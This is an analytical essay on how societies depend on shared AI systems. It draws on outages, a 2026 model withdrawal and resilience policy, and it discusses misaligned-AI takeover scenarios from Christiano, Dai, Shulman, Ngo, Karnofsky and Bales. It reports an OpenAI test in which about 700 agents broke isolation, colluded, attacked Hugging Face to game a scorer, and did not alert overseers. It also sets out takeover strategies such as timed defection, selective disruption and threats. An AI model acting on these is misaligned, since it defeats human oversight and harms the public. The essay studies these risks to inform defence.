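On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and disabled both models for everyone that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Officials had told Anthropic they acted because of a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and said competitors' models could be made to do similar things.

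The models came back on July 1, after 19 days, but customers could not have known in advance how long they would be gone. In June the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a median return date of July 22 for Fable 5, with an 80 percent range from June to the following January. A company can postpone its work for a week, but if the wait might last until January, it has to decide whether to move to something else.

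Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Opus 4.8 had already been answering the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone could have laid off staff or scrapped an older system because of it.

Mythos 5 was different because some security teams had been using the Mythos line to find flaws in their software. Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organizations earlier that month. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from people defending their systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former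 White House cybersecurity official, warned that such restrictions could slow the repair of flaws and push people toward less transparent workarounds.

These are complaints and predictions, and nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired because of the order. Customers lost whatever advantage the withdrawn models had over the next best ones. That loss could have been considerable for a security team looking for the hardest flaws, but it was probably small for an office worker who had been writing reports with Fable 5 since Tuesday.

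The order still showed how quickly one government could remove a model from customers everywhere, and it gave other countries a reason to want their own AI systems. Anthropic warned investors that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Spread, substitutes and repair

How far a stoppage spreads through a society depends more on which activities rely on the product than on how many people use it. The June order affected every customer of two models, and the September outages affected users of three competing services. The CrowdStrike update did more visible damage than either, although it affected less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers, because those machines were used to check in passengers and display patients' records.

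Substitutes existed in all four cases but varied in quality. Handwritten boarding passes take longer but still get passengers onto a plane, whereas Delta could not have rescheduled its crews on paper. After the June order, customers could choose among several models that were nearly as good. On September 3, many of the obvious replacements were also failing, and people fell back on older skills or took a break.

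Repair was fastest where a company could do it centrally. Anthropic fixed Claude without visiting its customers' offices, whereas technicians spent days going from one crashed Windows machine to the next. But central control also lets a provider withdraw a service from everyone at once. A model installed on a customer's own computers, like the Pentagon's copy of Claude, is safe from sudden withdrawal, but each customer may have to repair its own copy.

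The effects of the accidents also outlasted their causes. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little more than an hour, but Delta was still cancelling flights days later. AWS took about six times as long to recover fully as to restore the missing address. A provider's repair time can therefore be much too low an estimate of how long its customers will have problems.

### What a short outage can test

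People can usually wait out a three-hour outage. A laboratory can postpone routine tests until the afternoon, and a programmer can take an early lunch. If the laboratory lost its software for three weeks, it would need more staff, and the people covering the gap with overtime would be exhausted. Patients who could safely have waited a few hours might become seriously ill. A long outage could therefore do far more harm per hour than a short one.

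After an accident, engineers can also make repairs without interference from an attacker. CrowdStrike stopped sending its faulty update as soon as it understood the problem, and engineers at AWS did not have to worry about someone deliberately erasing the address again. The German engineers at Leuna could restart their plant in days, but had no way to prevent the next raid. A deliberate attacker could strike again during the recovery, attack the substitutes, or wait for a storm that already had emergency services fully occupied.

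The June order was deliberate, but it is a poor proxy for an attack. The government wanted to restrict two models, left customers free to use others, and lifted the restrictions within three weeks. Months earlier, it had also warned one large customer, the Pentagon, to stop using Anthropic. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

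Even so, the outages are evidence against the claim that society already depends so heavily on leading AI models that it could not function if they stopped. Some functions, such as card payments and keeping a power grid in balance, fail within seconds or minutes when the system that runs them stops and nothing can replace it. If such functions had depended on ChatGPT, Claude or Grok without a fallback, 34 minutes could have been long enough for shops to stop taking cards or for lights to go out. The reports of that morning instead describe people who couldn't write code or edit their texts.

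The evidence is weaker for slower functions, such as planning a factory's deliveries for next month, because a factory could lose its AI for three hours without anyone outside noticing. It is also limited evidence about a failure of every AI system at once, because Google reported no outage on September 3, some Claude models kept answering, and banks' own fraud detectors run separately from all of these services. But the closest thing to a trial mostly interrupted office work, which counts against the claim that a failure of only some AI systems could paralyse a country today.

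## What changes when the shared system is itself the adversary

A misaligned AI could interfere with repairs, as any deliberate attacker could, but it would also have advantages over an outsider. An outsider has to find out what a society depends on and then reach it. Allied planners left Germany's power stations alone partly because they overestimated, from a distance, how well the grid could cover for losses. An AI that schedules a country's freight would already know which routes are vital and have access to them through its work. In Clausewitz's example from 1814, Napoleon had to beat Blücher to break up the alliance against him, whereas an AI that turned against the people relying on it would be more like Blücher changing sides.

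The AI could also choose when to stop working. Suppose a country could manage without its AI on 360 days of the year, but not on the other 5, when storms or strikes have already used up its reserves. An accidental outage has a 1.4 percent chance (5 / 365) of starting on one of those 5 days, but a misaligned AI could wait for one. Many accidental outages that did little harm are therefore weak evidence about how much harm a deliberate one would do.

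A hostile AI that many people rely on could withhold its work, misdirect it, or threaten to do either. If it stops working, everyone notices and turns to whatever fallback they have, such as a paper map when a navigation app fails. Misdirection can last longer because the AI still seems to work, but it has to stay small enough to pass for ordinary error. A threat doesn't have to interrupt anything, and a government might give in because people would die if it switched the AI off. But a threat also reveals that the AI is hostile, and if people don't believe the threat, the AI gains nothing in return.

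Access to one system doesn't give an AI access to all of them. The military's copies of Claude run where Anthropic can't reach them, and other copies of Claude presumably can't either. An AI with copies in a thousand institutions has an insider in each, but the copies can't carry out a joint plan unless they somehow arrive at one.

### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of how such a turn might happen. It describes many AI systems that work for companies, police forces and armies for years before anything goes badly wrong, rather than one brilliant machine that takes its makers by surprise.

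1. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
2. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for their own ends. They score well too, because a good score is how a system gains influence.
3. People therefore can't pick these systems out by their scores. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence.
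4. As long as society could recover from a widespread failure, influence-seeking systems keep doing their jobs.
5. Once society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", these systems have more to gain from a catastrophe than from further cooperation.

The last step doesn't require any change in the AI. Suppose a system's goals make continued good behavior worth 10 to it, a successful takeover worth 100, and a failed attempt worth nothing. It gains by trying only if the chance of success is above 10 percent. While people have good fallbacks and the chance is 2 percent, it behaves well. If the fallbacks decay until the chance is 30 percent, the same system attempts a takeover, despite a record of good behavior that built up entirely while its chances were too low to make an attempt worthwhile.

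Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems like this. They could be common, because influence is useful for many goals and the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to fake them.

He expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few automated systems fail, the disturbance grows, and other systems face situations unlike anything in their training. Frightened people also make mistakes. He thinks this would probably cause a lot of obvious destruction, so it fits the claim of victory without mass killing less well than his other version, which has no visible catastrophe. In that version, military leaders "might issue an order and find it is ignored".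 They panic and try to respond, but the response has to go through the same systems.

The five-line argument that began with Clausewitz leaves out fallbacks, but in this scenario their loss sets off the attack. This also explains how separate systems might attack at about the same time without a single point connecting them, since each could notice that society had become unable to recover. But a system inside one freight company would find it hard to tell when that had happened, and it would expose itself if it misjudged.

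Some might well misjudge it. Christiano expects smaller failures along the way, such as an automated company that disappears with its customers' money. These would be useful warnings, but he adds that people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

### The dispute in the comments

Christiano's readers disagreed about how many AIs the scenario needs, whether it involves armies, and why powerful systems would want a collapse at all.

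Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a route with only one AI. Companies run by people lose a lot of effort to rivalry and misunderstanding, which limits how large they can usefully grow. AIs could avoid this by merging their goals or becoming copies of each other. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, but others would allow such mergers in order to get ahead of their competitors, until one AI controlled their whole economy. That AI would eventually gain a decisive advantage over humanity and use it. Christiano replied that he thought this would compound the risks he had described.

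In Dai's version, a country would have a center of gravity in the full sense, because everything in the country would depend on one AI. Humanity would not have one right away, because the countries that had forbidden the mergers would still have separate economies, and the AI would have to beat those countries too.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that Christiano's wording misled people. A summary in Vox had left the impression that no robot armies would be involved. Shulman thought that by then every effective army would be robotic, so AIs in conflict with people would control military force, and people could not fight back even if they united. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, but he stood by the image of the ignored order. He thought people would lose before AIs were strong enough to defeat a united humanity,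 because humanity isn't united and there are easier ways to fail than losing a war.

Shulman's point matters for the claim that an AI could win without much killing. If a freight AI ignores an order to send food, people can load trucks themselves, but they can't do much if armed machines guard the depot. So an AI that wins by ignoring orders still needs control of force, or at least needs people to lack it, even if nobody fires a shot.

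Shulman could also imagine AIs taking over some countries but not others. If several powers were closely matched, AIs might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control, and both the AI-controlled and human-controlled states might survive.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised the most basic objection, which is that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they should police each other and make collapse less likely. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day. The world might be unable to recover from so many coups, but that doesn't make the scenario likely.

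Dai answered that an AI might still prefer a catastrophe if it expected people to take back its influence later, or if it could seize their property in the confusion. People might also give it more power to deal with the emergency. He added that mass defection doesn't need a strong agreement. For example, in China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century, many military commanders became independent rulers at about the same time.

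The warlords are a good example of defection without a plan, but it left them fighting each other for years, with none in control of the country. If AIs in banks, ports and armies each seized what they could, people might suffer terribly, but the many AIs would be quarreling, and people could side with some against others. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. When he later returned to the essay, he became less confident in the scenario, partly because he hadn't specified how well AIs would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

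### Why separate systems might turn together

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a world in which AIs do most of the monitoring of other AIs, because people are too slow and understand too little. A single misbehaving AI then poses little danger, since the others would stop or report it. Joining a takeover makes sense for each AI only if the others will join too.

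This leaves two stable situations, much as in a revolt or a coup. In one, every system behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel. In the other, all the systems are rebelling, so none is afraid to. A war could push the world from the first to the second by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. So could a few early defections, if they convinced other systems that people were losing control. Christiano considered outcomes like this fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, rather than very likely.

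The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to join can greatly change the outcome of this kind of process. Suppose that in a crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, a second will join one rioter, a third will join two, and so on. The whole crowd ends up rioting. But if the second person waits for two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots.

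In the same circumstances, a hundred copies of one AI would all have the same threshold for acting. If each waits until 50 others have acted, none starts. If a war lowers the threshold to zero, they all start at once, without the smaller incidents that a more varied group would probably produce first. Copies might not even need to see others act, since each could work out that the others will probably decide as it does. Using different AIs could therefore provide earlier warning as well as reduce shared errors.

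Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has argued that if AIs acted together, they could defeat all of humanity even if none of them was smarter than a person. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running a copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year (10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years), and those copies could earn money to run more.

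The figures are deliberately rough, and they matter less than how Karnofsky uses them. He argues that if AIs belonging to different companies and governments cooperate against people, they won't keep each other in check as people often hope. That is correct, but his argument assumes the cooperation. He thinks there is at least a reasonable chance that AIs would share goals if developers built them in very similar ways.

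*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines one way alignment techniques might fail together. Developers hope to make AI safe by combining several techniques, so that one works if another fails. This adds little protection if the techniques share the same weaknesses.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques by asking which of seven conditions might make each one fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI abilities, early deception by the model, collusion between AIs, and good behavior in training that doesn't carry over to new situations.

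| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
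| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change how a model represents ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not act | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |

The three techniques at the top of the table, which are the cheapest to add to current models, share five weaknesses. The last two have fewer, but both would be expensive or would produce less capable AI, so companies have little reason to use them. Iterated amplification may also have more weaknesses than its low score indicates, since Dung and Mai mention deception and collusion as possible problems but don't count them in their table.

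Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because each withstands most of the problems that defeat the other. Both are vulnerable, however, to a model that behaves well in training and differently elsewhere, which is the problem Christiano's scenario depends on. In their analysis, only Scientist AI avoids it.

These scores are judgments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their work highly exploratory. Their analysis makes it more plausible that several companies' models could be misaligned at once, but the models wouldn't necessarily share the same goals. If one misaligned AI tries to maximize a bank's recorded profits and another tries to keep a port's cranes moving, they may have little to offer each other. Their only common interest might be stopping people from correcting them. That could still be enough for an alliance, as it was for the allies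 of 1814, who agreed on little besides opposing Napoleon.

### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, a test at OpenAI unintentionally provided some evidence about whether copies of an AI would cooperate. The company had given tens of thousands of AI agents cybersecurity tasks, with each agent supposedly isolated from the rest. Some found a way to communicate, and some of those attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

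OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

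The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. Most of those that joined the attack seemed to be seeking information about how the automated scorer worked. But some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. One agent became a kind of manager, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments from it, either directly or through other agents.

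*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI and none did, which is troubling for anyone who expects AIs to police each other. Many recognized that attacking a real company was outside their assignment. One reasoned that the task was impossible and "peers doing it", and carried on, much like a person in Granovetter's model of crowds who joins in once enough others have.

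Ngo's objection still holds, though, because it was about systems with a lot of influence to lose, and agents stuck on impossible tasks had almost nothing to lose. These agents also had an unusually strong common interest, since one method of fooling the scorer could have helped all of them. Copies of the same model working for a bank and a port would not have a common scorer to fool.

The share that joined also depends on which agents are counted. About 58 percent of the agents in contact took part (700 / 1,200), but if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 3.5 percent did. Most of the remaining agents never found the others, so the 3.5 percent figure doesn't mean that they would have refused. The 58 percent figure describes a group in which agents with impossible tasks were probably far more common than among the rest.

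According to Redwood Research, about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. There was therefore some cooperation between different models, but both came from OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. If so, the behavior might be easier to prevent than a general tendency to band together. It might also be common, since companies want agents that work well in teams.

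The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Even these findings are less certain than they look, because the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the enormous transcripts, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

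The incident shows that separate copies of an AI won't necessarily stay separate just because their developer intended them to, but it is poor evidence that they would seize a country. It also suggests that Dai exaggerated how easily AIs could cooperate, at least for this generation. The manager complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and the agents had to invent rules about who was in charge of what. Nobody knows how typical this was. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of AIs can do or tend to do.

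### An AI that needs electricity

The agents' activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended on July 12. The agents had broken into another company's systems, but they still ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Any AI depends on computers, which depend on a great deal of human work.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this to object to stories in which an AI suddenly kills everyone. Power stations need people to run them and factories to make their spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI that killed these people would soon stop running.

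The objection also applies to paralysis, and in one respect it is stronger there. Chips wear out slowly, and at the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, about half of them would still work after seven years. But a data center's backup generators typically hold enough fuel for a few days at most. If a blow to society stopped the power companies, the AI could shut down within a week, while farmers and soldiers could carry on without it.

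The standard reply is that an AI could learn to do all this work itself, using robots. AI Impacts answers that capable hands aren't the same as skill, since most people have good hands and still can't make a computer chip. An AI would have to practice before it could safely do without people, and people would notice a chip factory much more easily than a hidden goal.

This answer works against an AI that has to prepare in secret. It works much less well where delegation is widespread, because companies might ask the AI to run chip factories and power stations if that costs less. The AI could then practice openly, and its owners would count each success as progress. The protection would fade as people handed over physical work, though so far they have delegated much less of it than of writing and programming.

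A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it overlooks partial solutions because it never seriously considers the problem from the AI's side. For example, a misaligned AI could try to disrupt society selectively, so that governments might be unable to organize a response while power stations, and the people who run them, keep working. It would not have to replace those people until it had robots that could do their jobs.

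Selective disruption is hard to reconcile with the center-of-gravity argument. If a society's systems depend on each other so closely that one attack brings them all down, the AI would probably lose its own electricity too. An attacker could stop the government without stopping the grid only if the systems were fairly separate, in which case people might also be able to keep some of them running. An AI that already ran the systems would find selective disruption easier than a bomber would, since it could adjust what each one did instead of destroying it. But it would still need to know in advance which failures would spread, and operators have misjudged that even for systems they built.

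The AI might be able to make threats instead of causing disruption, and its power supply would stay intact. But people may doubt that it would carry out a threat that would destroy it too. Even a credible threat would have to work on very many people at once, including submarine crews and others prepared to retaliate after their government had fallen. AI Impacts makes a similar point about an AI that tried to persuade or enslave everyone with the skills it needs, because those people are spread across the world.

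Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophical analysis of what an AI takeover would involve, points out that an AI that needed human labor could pay people to work instead of conquering them. This might be cheaper and safer for the AI. Countries often trade for what they want because war is expensive and they might lose, and people could use AIs they still controlled to fight back.

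The incentive to use force might exist only for AIs of middling ability, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak AI can't gain power over people, while an extremely capable one has little use for their work and little to fear from them. An AI in between could be strong enough to control people and still have reasons to. If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this zone. But Bales also considers that the zone might not exist, because any AI able to control humanity would already be too capable to need to. Even then, people might not be safe, since an AI that doesn't need them has less reason to avoid harming them.

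The dependence objection is strong against a sudden, total collapse caused by today's AI, because that AI could not keep its own computers running afterward. The objection is weaker against threats and selective disruption, and it would largely disappear if AI-run robots maintained the grid and made the chips. People therefore have reason to watch physical automation as closely as they watch the abilities of language models.

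### Paralysis or control?

An AI that already ran a country's freight, payments and weapons could keep them all working but change whose purposes they served. It would have no need to paralyse the country by disabling them. Similarly, coup plotters don't usually blow up the radio station, because they want to use it.

Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to people, which helps show how much paralysis differs from control. In *domination*, AIs exercise illegitimate power over people, making them do what they otherwise wouldn't. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

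A paralysed country would suffer considerable incapacitation. Trains would stop, shops would run out of food, and nobody could organize relief. A country under an AI's control might look normal. People could go to work, buy food and raise children, but laws and orders would have no effect unless the AI allowed it. Those people would suffer disenfranchisement, possibly with little incapacitation. If the AI also threatened to cut off a city that disobeyed, they would suffer domination too.

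An AI would need a reason to seek this much control. According to Bales, controlling civilization would be of little use to a system whose goal is to give good advice on one stock trade within the next minute, but it might be very useful to a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever. He considers it an open question which kind of goal AIs will develop, and concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI.

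Of Christiano's two endings, the cascade of failures looks like paralysis, at least at first, while the ignored order is control, because the army still functions but no longer obeys its generals. Control better describes an AI that runs most of what a society needs, and it also avoids much of the trouble over electricity. Paralysis fits better if the AI can interrupt important functions but can't direct them, or if it needs to stop people from responding for a few days while it secures its position.

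Taking control of a center of gravity also differs from striking it, because the connecting point stays intact under a new holder. Echevarria's test is still useful, because whoever holds the point gains power over the rest only if the rest depends on it. Outages, though, mostly provide evidence about paralysis. A three-hour shutdown of an AI service can show which functions stop without it, but not whether a service that is working normally would still follow a government's orders in a crisis.

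## What keeps societies able to function without a shared AI

People need a way to carry on without an AI, whether it shuts down a country's services or keeps them running for its own ends. Much of their ability to do so today is an accidental result of companies competing, governments distrusting one another and people adopting AI slowly. Engineers and regulators have also added deliberate protections, but designed most of them for wars, power cuts and computer failures rather than AI.

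### Divisions that nobody designed for safety

Institutions could fail together because they share one model, because their different models fail in the same way, or because their systems depend on the same parts. The table shows how far today's divisions protect against each.

| Division | One shared model | Different models that fail alike | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate US and Chinese AI industries | Blocked between the two countries | Mostly open | Partly blocked, as China develops its own chips |
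| Competing providers | Blocked if customers spread out | Open | Open |
| Open-weight models run locally | Nobody can shut down every copy, but all copies have the same faults | Open | Shared clouds blocked; chips and software open |
| Uneven adoption | Blocked for those who don't use AI | Blocked for those who don't use AI | Partly open, since non-users need the same power and payments |

Anthropic prohibits access to its products from within China (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*), so a fault in Claude couldn't directly disable both the American and Chinese armed forces. But the two countries' AI industries are less separate than their governments. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which is one way weaknesses can spread between models. Later that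 year Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from China's Alibaba. Chip supplies, however, are becoming more separate. American export controls are meant to slow China down, but they also push Chinese companies toward Huawei's chips, which reduces the number of parts that both industries need.

Competition between American providers protects American customers better than foreign ones, because the providers are all subject to the US government. Two weeks after the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, OpenAI restricted the limited release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). A German hospital that had contracts with both companies could not have used the newest model from either, only their older ones.

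An open-weight model avoids this problem. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download a copy and run it without permission or an internet connection. If the June order had concerned such a model, copies already abroad would have kept working. The main obstacle is hardware. Some of the largest open models have about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. To run one copy, a customer would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and would have to get them before an outage.

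Uneven adoption helps only if the organizations without AI can do essential work. Suppose companies that plan without AI carry 30 percent of a country's freight, and food, medicine and fuel make up 25 percent of it. In principle these companies could carry all the essentials, if someone had the authority to make them leave other cargo behind. If their share fell to 20 percent a few years later, they could no longer do so, and possibly no one would have noticed the change.

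### A second provider

When one of n equally large AI providers fails, the others can take over all its work only if each has spare capacity of at least 1/(n − 1) of its normal load. That is 100 percent with two providers, 50 percent with three and 25 percent with five. AI companies have little reason to leave so many expensive chips idle.

Deciding in advance which work can wait costs much less than maintaining spare capacity. If two equal providers share the work and one fails, the other can still do half of it without any spare capacity, which is enough if only 40 percent is essential. The American telephone network similarly gives priority to calls from emergency officials when lines are busy. AI companies sell faster service to customers who pay more, but this may not give priority to essential users such as hospitals.

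According to *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), from the 1960s through the 1980s the US Defense Department required at least two plants to be able to make its critical chips. The essay proposes a similar rule for AI, so that agencies would not depend entirely on Nvidia's hardware. The old policy guarded mainly against trouble at one factory, because the second plant often made the same design under license and would have reproduced any design error. AI buyers have to worry about both factory trouble and design errors, and a chip from AMD would not help much if the trouble were at TSMC, which makes chips for both AMD and Nvidia.

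Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). This is usually safer than keeping a second cloud in reserve, because staff soon notice if a cloud in daily use stops working. But Form3 has become so important that the British government now counts it among the suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. Its customers still depend on one company, even though that company uses several clouds, much as the Pentagon depends on one system, Maven, even though it has several models.

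### Working by hand and in separate parts

In December 2015, a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Technicians drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to most customers within about six hours. The equipment still had manual switches, and the crews knew how to use them. Some analysts warned that more heavily automated American utilities might have found this harder.

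In March 2019, criminals locked many of the computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with about 35,000 employees. Some plants kept running by hand, using paper orders, and retired workers came back to help. The company survived without paying the criminals, but the attack cost it tens of millions of dollars. In twenty years, a company that automates today may have no retired workers who know how to do the work by hand.

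A network can also limit damage by splitting into parts that can each run on their own. Engineers call such a part of a power grid an island, and it needs its own power stations and its own means of matching supply to demand. Lithuania tested running alone as an island for about ten hours in April 2023. In February 2025 all three Baltic states disconnected from the Russian grid, ran together as an island for about a day, and then joined the rest of the European Union's grid. The whole project took years and cost about €1.6 billion.

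On February 24, 2022, hours before Russia invaded, Ukraine disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a trial planned to last a few days. It never reconnected to them, and its grid ran alone through three weeks of war before joining Europe's.

These results are unusually good because the operators actually cut the connection. But islands only stop failures that travel along the connection, so they wouldn't stop a fault in an AI that all of them use. The parts also need to be able to reconnect. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco.

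### Paying offline and living off stocks

People in the Nordic countries use little cash, so these countries have had to think about how people will pay when the network is down. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, agreed with banks, card companies and retailers that people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a communications failure of up to seven days. It set July 1, 2026 as the deadline. The shop's terminal checks the customer's PIN against the chip in the card, stores the payment, and sends it to the bank once the connection returns.

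This works because it skips some of the bank's checks. The bank can't confirm that the customer has enough money, and its fraud detector can't flag the payment in time to stop it. Banks can accept some extra losses for a week, but thieves would probably exploit the arrangement if it lasted for months. Only a long outage would fully test it, including whether shops would still have power for their terminals.

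Sweden's neighbors have chosen other fallbacks. Finland has a state system of backup accounts for customers whose bank can't operate. In October 2024, Norway strengthened people's right to pay in cash. Cash works without AI, but it is useful only if people keep some at home and shops have change.

Stocks give people time to start a fallback, and they last longer if the fallback does part of the job. A hospital with five days' worth of medicine runs out in five days if deliveries stop completely. If dispatchers working by hand can deliver 60 percent of normal supplies, the stock shrinks by only 0.4 days' worth each day and lasts 12.5 days (5 / 0.4). Members of the International Energy Agency that import more oil than they export are already required to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

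An organization can keep last week's delivery schedule or a list of trusted customers for use when a shared AI is unavailable, though it can't decide in advance about a payment that a customer will make next Tuesday. These records are poor substitutes for an AI that responds to events, but on an ordinary day last week's schedule might get most of the trucks to the right places.

### Rules for shared suppliers

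The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires the registers of technology suppliers, also makes banks and insurers test their continuity plans at least once a year. For most of them, the tests must include switching to backup systems. They also need an exit plan for suppliers that support critical functions. As a last resort, authorities can require a bank to stop using a critical supplier's service, but this power is of little use if the bank cannot carry out its exit plan.

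Britain's regime for critical third parties is newer. Wraight reports that the first four designations, all of cloud providers, took effect on July 13, 2026, and that the Treasury added five more companies on November 17. In International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, says the regime is needed because one failure can "reverberate across the financial system" when thousands of firms use the same provider. The nine companies include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI models as well as cloud services, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

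Under the regime, regulators oversee only specific services rather than whole companies, and Wraight notes that financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers. The regime is too new to have much of a record. Regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover its cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

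DORA makes banks assess whether they rely too much on one supplier, but neither regime caps how much of a country's finance one AI may run. The continental European power grid offers a model for such a cap. Engineers plan it to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and keep enough reserves to replace it. A government could similarly find out how much freight its dispatchers could take over from an AI at a day's notice, then limit each model to that amount. These caps wouldn't be enough if several models were likely to fail together.

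Sienicki and Sienicki propose limits on what an AI may do by itself. A system might be allowed to recommend a payment but not make it, or to read records but not change them. They would require stronger authorization for actions with greater consequences, with checks that are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. This helps only if the people who approve the actions have time to refuse.

### National AI systems

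After the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, politicians outside the United States called for AI that Washington couldn't turn off. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had been using Fable 5 before it was withdrawn. The hospitals can't have come to depend on it much in three days, but the next model to be withdrawn might have been in use for three years.

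Austria responded quickly, urging the EU by the end of June to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). Such a move might reduce the US government's power over the company, but it would give European governments the power to restrict it.

Others involve public money. Canada's budget proposes financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity (NetNewsLedger, *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre*, 2026). In Britain, an advisory body warned in October that the country risked becoming merely a valuable customer for other countries' AI (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026). The British government has a £1.1 billion plan (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*). In November it invested in Fractile, a company that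 designs AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026), and on December 2 it named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026).

These sums are small by the standards of the leading companies. The whole British plan is worth about $1.44 billion, enough for roughly five weeks of Anthropic's reported rent for one data center in Memphis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) objects more generally that the most important AI systems need massive amounts of capital, talent and energy, and depend on global supply chains. If Britain designs its own chips, for example, it still needs a foreign factory to make the most advanced ones.

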